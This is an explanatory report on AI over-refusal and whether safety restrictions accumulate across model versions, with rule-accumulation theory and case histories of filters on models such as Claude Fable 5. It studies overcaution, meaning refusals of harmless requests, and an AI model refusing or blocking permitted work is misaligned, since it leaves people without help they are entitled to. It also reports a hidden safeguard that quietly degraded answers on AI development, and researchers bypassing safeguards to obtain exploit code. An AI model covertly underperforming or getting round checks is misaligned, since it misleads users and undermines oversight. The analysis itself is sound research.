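# Accumulating safety restrictions and over-refusal across AI model generations

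## How AI systems come to refuse, and what it means for restrictions to accumulate

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". The person asking wants to stop a running program written in the programming language Python, which is a routine task for programmers. But the wording resembles a question about killing an animal, so a chatbot with strict safety training may decline to answer.

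Developers restrict their models because a system that can debug software can also help with fraud, hacking or weapons. A restriction is any rule, trained behavior or filter that makes an AI system decline or limit a kind of request. Developers often add one after an incident, a lawsuit or a public complaint. If they rarely removed any, each model version would inherit the last version's restrictions and refuse slightly more harmless requests. Whether this happens is an open question, since some measures of over-refusal have fallen and others have risen. The question is hard to settle partly because a refusal can come from the model's training, written instructions or a separate filter, which differ in how easily a developer can undo them.

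### Where a refusal arises

A model can refuse the python question even if no one wrote a rule against it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it on examples of good answers. Safety post-training includes harmful requests paired with refusals, but these pairs don't mark which words made the request harmful, so the model can learn to associate refusal with the harmless words too.

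Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They then tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose refusals others had already removed. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After further training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included harmless examples, at four times the weight, it still refused 71%. The model refused vaguer rewordings less often, but after the mixed training it still refused 45% of the vaguest group. In a related run, the model also refused 96% of a set of school arithmetic problems, so it was much cruder than anything a commercial developer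 would release. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the mechanism, but not of how often it operates in products.

Lu and colleagues got a milder result from a more ordinary recipe. They trained three small open models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe refusals. The two larger models then turned away more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless look-alikes passed 20%. The explanation they give is that training a model to give response y to prompt x also changes the probability of y for some other prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts are inside the model:

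ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how much the two prompts push the model's parameters in the same direction. K stayed high throughout training between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, so training the model to refuse a question about murder also trained it, to some extent, to refuse the harmless question about Python.

Only someone who can retrain the model can remove this kind of habit. For closed models that means the developer, who has the opportunity with each round of post-training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer has to teach the distinction that the earlier training blurred, because the habit is not a separate rule that can be deleted, and the repair may be partial. Xue and colleagues trained a Llama model that refused 57% of one set of benign questions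 when its training data included about 22,000 generic harmless examples. With only 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests, it refused 21%, compared with 5% before any safety training. The share of harmful requests that got through on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, can be changed much faster than the model itself. An instruction to avoid violent topics, read too literally, would be enough to make a model refuse the python question. Developers also use the system prompt to correct a fault temporarily, until they have trained a later model not to show it. In April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and then needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of the model. That fault was unrelated to refusals,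 but the same difference in speed applies to changes that affect them.

Deleting an instruction from a system prompt is as quick as adding it. However, the updates listed in Anthropic's *System prompts* apply to the company's own apps and do not affect businesses that connect to its Claude models through the programming interface. The programmer Simon Willison, who spotted a new paragraph on illegal drugs in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, also found that Anthropic leaves other parts of the prompt unpublished.

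A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as risky. It can stop the python question even where the model would have answered. After Anthropic tightened a cybersecurity filter in June 2026, the filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A block may end the exchange or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can set them off. It adds that the fallback model has its own safety systems, which can block the request again.

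When counting refusals, it matters which part of the system produced them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the system blocks the request, from model-level refusals, where the model declines in words. It detects model-level refusals by searching the start of each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This search would miss a fallback to a weaker model, because the weaker model's reply reads like any other answer. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that Anthropic's interface labels both events a refusal, and that a category such as "cyber" or "bio" identifies the classifier responsible.

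Developers usually control these filters, but some give customers partial control. Google's *Safety settings* lets businesses that build on its Gemini models choose a blocking threshold for each category of harm in each request. The default for recent models is off, and a customer can undo a stricter choice by changing one setting. Customers can't change some protections, such as those for child safety. Changing which kinds of content a filter can distinguish takes longer because the filter has to be retrained. Anthropic had its tighter cybersecurity filter ready in under three weeks. Loosening a biology filter took several weeks of rewriting its rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining and checking, as described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

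Because developers stack these layers, removing a restriction from one of them may change nothing for the user. OpenAI trained its Astra model to refuse harmful hacking requests, then added further protections against misuse and monitoring that can halt activity. It warned that these safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

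### Two kinds of error

A system that screens requests can wrongly refuse a harmless one (a false positive) or answer a harmful one (a false negative). A typical filter scores how likely each request is to be harmful and blocks any that score above a threshold. The invented counts below show what happens to 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests when a developer makes a filter stricter and then replaces it with a better one.

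| Filter and setting | Harmless requests blocked (of 1,000) | Harmful requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, lenient | 10 | 30 |
| Filter A, medium | 30 | 18 |
| Filter A, strict | 80 | 10 |
| Filter B | 8 | 8 |

Filter A scores some harmless requests higher than some harmful ones, so each setting that catches more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones. Filter B separates the two groups better, catching more harmful requests and blocking fewer harmless ones than filter A does at any of its three settings.

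In live use, making a filter stricter can block far more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught than in the table, because harmful requests may be rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, moving filter A from lenient to strict would catch 20 more of them and block about 70,000 more harmless requests.

Developers sometimes accept over-refusal on purpose. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The right width for this margin depends on how severe the harm would be, but a filter's score may not reflect severity. Google notes that its filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. In its example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might score higher than one about a robot slashing someone, which many people would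 consider worse.

Among the language models of 2023 and 2024, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble them, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. The two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

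Better filters have since weakened that link. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that guards mainly against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The system's first version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless queries. In the newer version, a probe that needs little computing power screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, then passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computing time but does not itself cause a refusal. Over a month of live traffic, the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original, and it also resisted attacks better. *Safe responses matter* (2026) reports that, for models that handle images, filters that look only at the request over-refuse, while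 one that takes the model's output into account reduces over-refusal without losing detection. Whole models can also reduce both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra did so compared with its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A fair comparison between versions has to track both errors, either side by side or through a combined score such as Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused.

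### What the accumulation claim asserts

The claim that restrictions accumulate has three parts: developers add restrictions after incidents, they rarely remove them, and over-refusal rises as a result. Each part needs its own test, because one could be true while another is false.

Dated records would count against the claim that incidents prompt new restrictions if most restrictions were introduced without an incident, for example because a developer's own tests had found a new model more dangerous than the last. Timing alone is weak evidence either way, because AI incidents are so frequent that almost any new rule will follow one. The evidence is stronger when a developer names the incident or the rule fits its details.

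To support the claim that developers do remove restrictions, the same records would have to show them retiring restrictions as fast as they add them. A restriction also counts as retired if it is narrowed so far that it no longer prevents the responses it used to prevent. When a line disappears from a published system prompt, the developer may have dropped the rule, or may have trained the same behaviour into the new model, in which case the restriction remains. Trained habits appear on no public list, so an outsider can detect their removal only by trying the old requests on the new model.

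Rising over-refusal is the easiest of the three to measure and the hardest to explain. If restrictions multiplied across versions but the refusal rate on the same harmless requests stayed flat or fell, that would be strong evidence against the claim that accumulating restrictions increase over-refusal. So would an experiment in which adding one restriction to an otherwise unchanged system did not increase refusals of harmless requests. A rising rate would not prove the claim, since a developer can also raise the rate by making an old filter stricter. Falling rates need careful interpretation too. Later versions of GPT-3.5-turbo refused fewer of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, but Cui and colleagues found that they had also become less safe. A more lenient threshold would produce both changes.

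Much of the disagreement about accumulation comes from treating the number of rules, the over-refusal rate and the number of people affected as one quantity. A new rule doesn't change the over-refusal rate if the model already refused what it forbids. A wider safety margin raises the rate even though no rule has been added. Rules also differ in scope, so one filter that covers nearly all of biology will block more harmless work than a dozen rules about particular drugs.

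The over-refusal rate depends on which requests are in the test. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 harmless prompts in OR-Bench, all of which were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The 0.05% that Anthropic measured came from ordinary traffic, most of which doesn't resemble anything dangerous, so the gap between the two figures is very little evidence of improvement.

Even if the rate of over-refusal stays the same, it affects more people as use grows. In spring 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent one harmless request a week, a rate of 0.05% would have meant 250,000 refusals a week. Over-refusal can also be rare overall but frequent for some users. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, when they blocked almost every question about biology. Most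 users would seldom have noticed them, but a biology teacher would have seen nearly every question about the subject go to a weaker model.

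## Theory: why rules are added faster than they are removed

Governments, universities and building firms have long struggled to remove old rules. Social scientists have counted these rules over decades and tried to explain why organizations add rules faster than they remove them. Their explanations may not apply to AI, because a developer can retrain its model several times a year, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

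### Rulebooks that grow

Political scientists use the term policy accumulation for governments adding policies faster than they remove them. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) describes one way to measure it. Researchers draw a grid for a field such as environmental policy, with the problems a government could address on one side and the tools it could use, such as subsidies or legal standards, on the other. A country's score is the share of the grid that its laws fill. Italy's environmental policies filled 5% of the grid in 1976 and 37% in 2018. Across 21 developed countries, the average score grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020. A law that only replaces an older one doesn't raise the score, so rewriting existing laws can't explain the growth.

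A policy gets harder to remove as it ages, because it gives some groups money or advantages and those groups organize to defend it. Christoph Knill's study of 25 countries found that policies accumulated in all of them, and accumulated more where the officials who write policies work apart from those who carry them out (Goltings, 2026, *When policies pile up*).

Adding rules can make a rulebook less strict. Adam, Hurka and colleagues point out in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that governments that legalize prostitution or abortion usually replace a ban with detailed conditions, so the number of rules rises while people gain freedom. An AI developer that replaced a blanket refusal with five narrow conditions would likewise have more rules but probably fewer refusals. The book also argues against mass deregulation, because much of the accumulated policy has made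 water cleaner and people healthier.

Workplace safety is a closer parallel to AI restrictions. Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. Clutter builds up when organizations duplicate a safety activity, extend it to work that doesn't need it, or specify it in too much detail. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), published by the Australian professional body AIHS, reports that construction companies often responded to serious incidents with blanket requirements that also covered work where the risk was absent. Other practices continued out of habit after they no longer served a purpose. In *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, published by the safety software seller myosh, a researcher says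 that none of the organizations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity.

The number of rules does not have to grow at an ever-faster rate, however. James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou traced Stanford University's written rules from 1891 to 1987, on subjects from the student honor system to purchasing, according to a review of their book, *The Dynamics of Rules* (2003). *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002), a Finnish review of the same book, reports that new rules outnumbered the ones that disappeared, but growth was not exponential. The rulebook also did not simply expand with the university. *Limits to bureaucratic growth* (Schulz, 1998) used records from a large American research university and found that the more rules it had, the more slowly it made new ones, contrary to the old idea that rules breed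 rules. Schulz attributes this to existing rules already covering most problems, which leaves fewer surprises to prompt new ones.

Evidence from other rule systems is mixed. *Three Centuries of the Laws of Cricket Reveal Core Principles* (Chia, Youn and colleagues, 2026) found that the Laws of Cricket have grown exponentially over 268 years. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), which examined 462 revisions to 183 rules at three American agencies, found that regulators often revise old rules even when they aren't formally required to. A revision can lengthen a rule or narrow it, so this shows that agencies maintain their rules, not necessarily that they remove them.

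### Why people think of adding first

Part of the explanation may be that removal doesn't occur to people. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) tested this in eight experiments. In one, participants saw a Lego roof resting on a single block at the corner of a wide pillar, above a small figure. They could earn a dollar by making the roof stable, but each added piece cost 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block so that the roof rested on the pillar.

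Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that only 40 of 98 people removed pieces. When the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 did. Both groups knew that removal was free, according to UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, so the reminder seems to have worked by bringing the option to mind. People were also more likely to subtract after practice and less likely to when distracted. Outside the laboratory, the researchers counted suggestions sent to an organization's incoming leader and found eight additions for every subtraction.

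The size of the effect is less certain. In a replication by Fillon and colleagues, participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. But *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reports mixed results from a smaller group. Adults showed no preference for adding on neutral grid puzzles. In the Lego task, a bias appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Swedish adults subtracted more often than American adults.

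Language models can show the same bias toward adding. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, asked people and GPT-4o to make a grid symmetrical or to change the length of a summary. GPT-4o added in 96% of its answers and people in 54%. In the grid task with neutral wording, the share of people who added fell from 71% to 38% when removal took fewer steps, while GPT-4o still added in about 94% of its answers. If a developer let such a model edit safety instructions, the instructions might therefore get longer. But GPT-4o is an old model, and its results on a grid puzzle are a poor guide to how a newer model would edit a policy.

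These experiments help explain why nobody suggests removing a rule, but they are less useful for explaining why an organization would reject that suggestion.

### Who takes the blame

Suppose an employee of an AI company removes a restriction on questions about medicine doses, and a month later someone is harmed after getting an answer that the old rule would have blocked. The victim and the date can be identified, and the company can look up who approved the change. If the employee had kept the rule, nurses, carers and parents would each have spent a few minutes finding the answer elsewhere, and most of them would not have complained.

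The loss to users can still be large. If the rule blocks 100,000 harmless questions a year and each refusal wastes five minutes, people lose about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's full-time work. An employee who considered only the personal consequences would keep the rule even if those hours mattered more than the small chance of harm. The employee also can't easily defend removing the rule by showing that it did nothing, because any harm it prevented would have left no record.

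Observers of other organizations describe similar pressures. In *Who removes rules*, the software engineer Thorsten Ball notes that asking whether a company needs a process sounds like opposing the aim behind it. Hal Arkes, a psychologist who studies decisions, told Science News that leaders make friends by adding people and money, while cuts have serious downsides. Politicians facing an election propose new policies partly to show that they are active, according to research reviewed by Hinterleitner and colleagues. A company criticized after an incident has a similar reason to announce a new safeguard. These arguments and observations don't measure how much blame affects decisions, so this explanation has weaker support than the growth figures do.

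Blame can also push developers to remove restrictions. A chatbot's absurd refusal can embarrass its developer publicly, with a dated screenshot as evidence, and customers can switch to a competitor, while citizens usually can't switch governments. If a restriction falls heavily on one profession, its members have more reason to complain than a large public that encounters it once a year.

### When the number of rules levels off

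How many rules pile up depends on both additions and removals. Let S(t) be the number of rules in year t, a the number that a developer adds each year, and r the share of existing rules that it removes each year:

S(t+1) = S(t)(1 − r) + a

The number of rules stops changing when removals equal additions, at S = a/r. The table shows an invented developer that starts with no rules and adds 12 a year.

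| Share removed each year | Rules after 3 years | Rules after 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 120 | Never levels off |
| 10% | 33 | 78 | 120 |
| 50% | 21 | 24 | 24 |

After three years the first two rows are almost the same, although one rulebook will level off and the other won't. ChatGPT appeared only in 2022, so a rise in the number of restrictions since then would be little help in predicting where that number will end up. An estimate of the removal rate would help much more.

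The model treats yearly additions, a, as constant. If additions slow down as rules accumulate, as Schulz found, the total can level off without any removals. For example, if each existing rule reduced yearly additions by 0.05, a developer that never removed anything would stop adding rules at 240. If additions instead grew in proportion to the existing rules, and faster than removals, the total would grow exponentially, as the Laws of Cricket have.

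In the model, every rule also has the same chance of removal, which is unlikely for AI developers, who intend some instructions as temporary fixes. Suppose that 10 of the 12 yearly additions are temporary fixes and the other two are permanent, and that the developer removes half of its existing temporary fixes each year. The temporary fixes level off at 20, but the permanent rules keep increasing by two a year. After ten years, the developer would be removing about a quarter of its rules each year, and the total would still be rising.

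### How small errors combine

Users notice the number of rules only through the requests that those rules block. Suppose a developer has fifty rules, each of which wrongly catches 0.1% of harmless requests. A reviewer looking at any one of them might reasonably call the error negligible. But if the rules err independently, a harmless request has to get past all fifty, and the share that fails to do so is:

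1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.049

Together the rules would block about 4.9% of harmless requests. The figure would be 0.1% if they all caught exactly the same requests, and 5% if no two rules caught the same request.

Rules on unrelated subjects, such as drugs and elections, will rarely block the same harmless request, so their error rates nearly add up. A trained habit and a filter aimed at the same danger probably overlap much more, since wording that sets off one is likely to set off the other. If the fifty rules formed ten groups of five, with identical errors within each group and independent errors between groups, they would block about 1% of harmless requests.

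Overlap also affects what a developer can learn by removing a rule. If the rules' errors are independent, deleting one of the fifty would lower the combined rate by about 0.1 percentage points. If the errors overlap completely, the developer would see no improvement until it had deleted all fifty. If it tested the rules one at a time, restoring each before trying the next, it would wrongly conclude that none of them caused errors.

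The same reasoning applies to a rule's marginal benefit, which is the harm it prevents that nothing else would have. If two filters stop the same attack, each has zero marginal benefit against it, but removing both would let the attack through. Adam and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in government, where a policy's effect depends on the other policies in place and evaluations become harder to interpret as policies accumulate.

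### What retraining changes

Old laws can stay in the legal code long after they have stopped making sense. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a code degrades as its provisions become obsolete, unlawful or incoherent. A trained habit, by contrast, survives in a new model only if the new training produces it again. A developer that rebuilds its safety examples from scratch may lose an old restriction without anyone deciding to remove it.

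Whether old restrictions carry over to a new model depends largely on what the developer reuses. If it keeps last year's safety examples and adds this year's, the old habits are likely to return, and restrictions accumulate in the training data. Retraining can also preserve a written rule as a trained habit. Filters carry over more directly, much as statutes do, because a developer can attach an existing one to a new model.

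Given these possibilities, the removal rate for AI restrictions is very uncertain. A developer that released two new models a year and lost 30% of its old restrictions each time would still have 49% of them after a year, which is close to the bottom row of the table. A developer that kept every restriction would be in the top row.

AI also differs from government in enforcement. According to Hinterleitner and colleagues, the number of environmental policies in the 21 countries grew fivefold while the capacity to carry them out stayed roughly constant, and overburdened officials may enforce only some of the rules. An obsolete AI restriction can do more damage than an obsolete law, which may go unenforced, because a forgotten filter still checks every request it receives. However, a developer can count the requests a filter blocks much more easily than a government can count the hours people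 lose to an unnecessary form.

### Rules whose reason nobody remembers

The English writer G. K. Chesterton argued that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why someone put it there before removing it. This principle, now known as Chesterton's fence, also applies to AI safeguards. For example, a company might filter out requests to decode random-looking strings of letters to stop attackers from hiding harmful requests in code. A new employee might think the filter absurd if the colleagues who added it have left. Years without such an attack wouldn't show that the filter is useless, because the filter may be the reason there were none.

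Research on government rules supports some of this caution. Hinterleitner and colleagues cite work on "green tape", meaning effective rules that help an organization function, and warn that it is hard to tell from a count of rules which ones are superfluous. But the outdated procedures on construction sites show that a rule can remain in place after the reason for it is gone. Chesterton's principle therefore supports investigating old rules rather than keeping them all, and writing down the reason for each new one, perhaps with a review date.

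An AI developer can investigate what a rule does more easily than a legislature can. It can switch off a filter in a test copy of the system, send the copy harmful and harmless requests, and compare the answers. But this test covers only the attacks that someone thought to include, and a forgotten rule may guard against an attack that nobody remembers.

The analogy only partly applies to trained habits. Nobody intended Xue and colleagues' experimental model to refuse school arithmetic problems, so there was no original reason to find. Developers should be more willing to remove an accidental habit than a deliberate rule, provided the retraining doesn't also weaken refusals they want to keep.

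### Predictions for AI

If AI developers behave like the construction firms, the restrictions they add after an incident should reach well beyond the requests that caused it. Researchers can check this using dated case histories. If the blame argument is right, developers will loosen a restriction sooner when it burdens a vocal group, such as biologists, than when it slightly inconveniences many members of the general public. Early loosening of restrictions that few people had complained about would be evidence against the argument.

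Counting the lines that a developer adds and drops between published versions of a system prompt would give rough estimates of a and r for written instructions. The estimates wouldn't cover filters or behavior learned in training. They would also overstate removals, because a developer may drop a line once the model has been retrained to follow the rule without it.

The calculation about combined errors predicts that the more a new rule overlaps with existing ones, the less it will increase over-refusal. Researchers can check this with controlled tests that add a single rule.

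For successive models, the prediction depends on whether old restrictions survive retraining. If they do, and old and new restrictions mostly block different harmless requests by mistake, later versions should refuse more of a fixed set of harmless requests, unless the developer has also made the old restrictions more precise. A falling refusal rate wouldn't be enough to tell whether the developer had removed old restrictions or improved them.

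## Case histories: restrictions added after incidents and what became of them

Eight cases from 2015 to 2026 offer a first test of the predictions about overly broad restrictions and vocal groups. Three concern Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose filters the company revised several times in five months and described in unusual detail.

### Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a classifier that sent cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic based this first version on its own tests rather than an incident. The tests had shown that the underlying model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic set a much wider safety margin than at any earlier launch. In the launch announcement, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false positives. SC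 Media reported that security researchers were already complaining about blocks on harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of the findings, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders.

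Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported behavior. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also increased the number of harmless coding requests flagged, but Anthropic didn't say by how much.

The new classifier's benefit is harder to find, because an attacker it blocked could have got the same help from other models. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's lowest tier.

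In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and debugging as benign work that the filter isn't meant to block. By Anthropic's own standard, the June restriction mostly stopped low-risk behavior and also blocked harmless work.

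Anthropic still had reasons to add the classifier. A wide safety margin is meant to ensure that someone who gets past the filter reaches only fairly harmless behavior. If a developer leaves a known bypass open, attackers can build on it. The new safeguards may also have helped bring the model back. Anthropic presented them as its answer to the government's order, though it did not say that the government had made them a condition of lifting the controls. If they did help, most users were probably better off with an overly sensitive filter than without Fable 5.

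Anthropic next made exceptions for some users while leaving the public filter in place. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026), the company made the less restricted version of the model, Claude Mythos 5, available through its code-scanning product. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't prompt the model directly, which makes the model much harder to steer toward an attack. The company also planned to expand a program that gives vetted security teams looser filters.

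The public filter changed with Fable 5.1 on September 1. The new version is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, much the same kind of work that led to the June shutdown. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the model still hands some tasks to Opus models, including writing exploits, penetration testing (simulated attacks that check a system's defenses) and searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic draws the line at compiled programs because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't.

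Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Only part of that drop can come from the filter getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because some requests that the old filter was supposed to block were now permitted.

Separate evidence indicates that accuracy improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model describes a test on sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of them than Fable 5 had, though more than the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch, so the September changes should have more than undone the June tightening. The two versions were about equally hard for an automated attacker to bypass.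 An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. One of the 11 possible breaches the firm reported was finding and repairing a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy now allowed.

Commercial pressure probably contributed. The loosening addressed a major complaint from developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

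Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. If the two 60% cuts compounded, Fable 5.2 would block about 16 requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked over the summer. This is a rough estimate, because the first figure is for interventions per Claude Code session and the second is for blocks across three products. Block counts can also fall because frustrated users have stopped asking.

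The June restriction is therefore partly lifted. The model may now look for flaws in source code, but it still may not write the kind of demonstration that appeared in the Amazon report, even though Anthropic had found that much weaker models could also write the one in the report. On its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, Anthropic still advises security teams to apply for verification if the filter disrupts legitimate work.

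### Fable 5's biology filter

The biology filter also began as a precaution. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 it widened the filter to cover almost all of biology, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research that the narrow filter would allow, and because the model could now do real scientific work. In one test, models of this class did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

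The unnecessary refusals were almost all in a few subjects. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused and once counting those refusals as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference implies that Fable 5 refused at least 38% of those questions and that Opus 4.8 answered most of the refused ones correctly, so users with the fallback switched on could usually still get an answer.

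On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower filter after several weeks of revision. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules that separates permitted from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. After getting comments from experts and retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

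*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says the safeguards were rewritten, not removed. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork gained most from the change, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

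The main text of the announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the filter missed before and after the change, or the share of harmless biology requests that the new filter still blocks. Without these numbers, readers can't tell from the 85% figure whether the filter became more accurate. Suppose the old filter blocked 900 harmless and 100 harmful requests a day. A new filter that blocked 50 harmless and 100 harmful requests would cut the total by 85%. A filter that blocked 90 harmless and 60 harmful requests would cut it by the same amount, but would let through 40 harmful requests that the old one blocked.

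Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways, first in August as a cut in all biology-related fallbacks, and then in the Fable 5.1 announcement as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second version would be better evidence of accuracy, but it would leave out research requests, where harmless and dangerous work are hardest to tell apart.

Biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2, according to Pogorelec, although the filter still covers most biology research. Researchers can apply for access to a less restricted model through a verification program that Anthropic developed with the US government.

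### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, and no incident preceded this one either. Anthropic worried that its model would speed up rival developers whose systems might be just as dangerous and less well protected. When Fable 5 detected a request about building frontier language models, such as designing chips for AI training, it would keep answering, but less capably and without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's list of possible methods, which included rewriting the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

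Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The harm extended beyond that share because a researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or the restriction had degraded its answer. The Interconnects writer, who builds models professionally, concluded that he could no longer trust Fable 5 for that work. A count of refusals would also miss these degraded answers, as it would miss some fallbacks.

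Researchers and policy experts protested within hours of the release. By the next day Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic would now openly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with cybersecurity and biology requests.

The change may have increased over-refusal. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few false positives. The company also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic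 to drop the restriction. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, still lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks among the requests that trigger a fallback.

### Older cases

The oldest case dates from June 2015, when the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label. When WIRED tested the app in 2018 on tens of thousands of pictures, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing, even though the collection included many animals. The New York Times ran a similar test in May 2023, and the app still couldn't find gorillas. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the labels didn't outweigh the risk of harm. That judgment is easy to understand, since few people need to search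 their photos for apes and repeating the error even once would have caused a major scandal.

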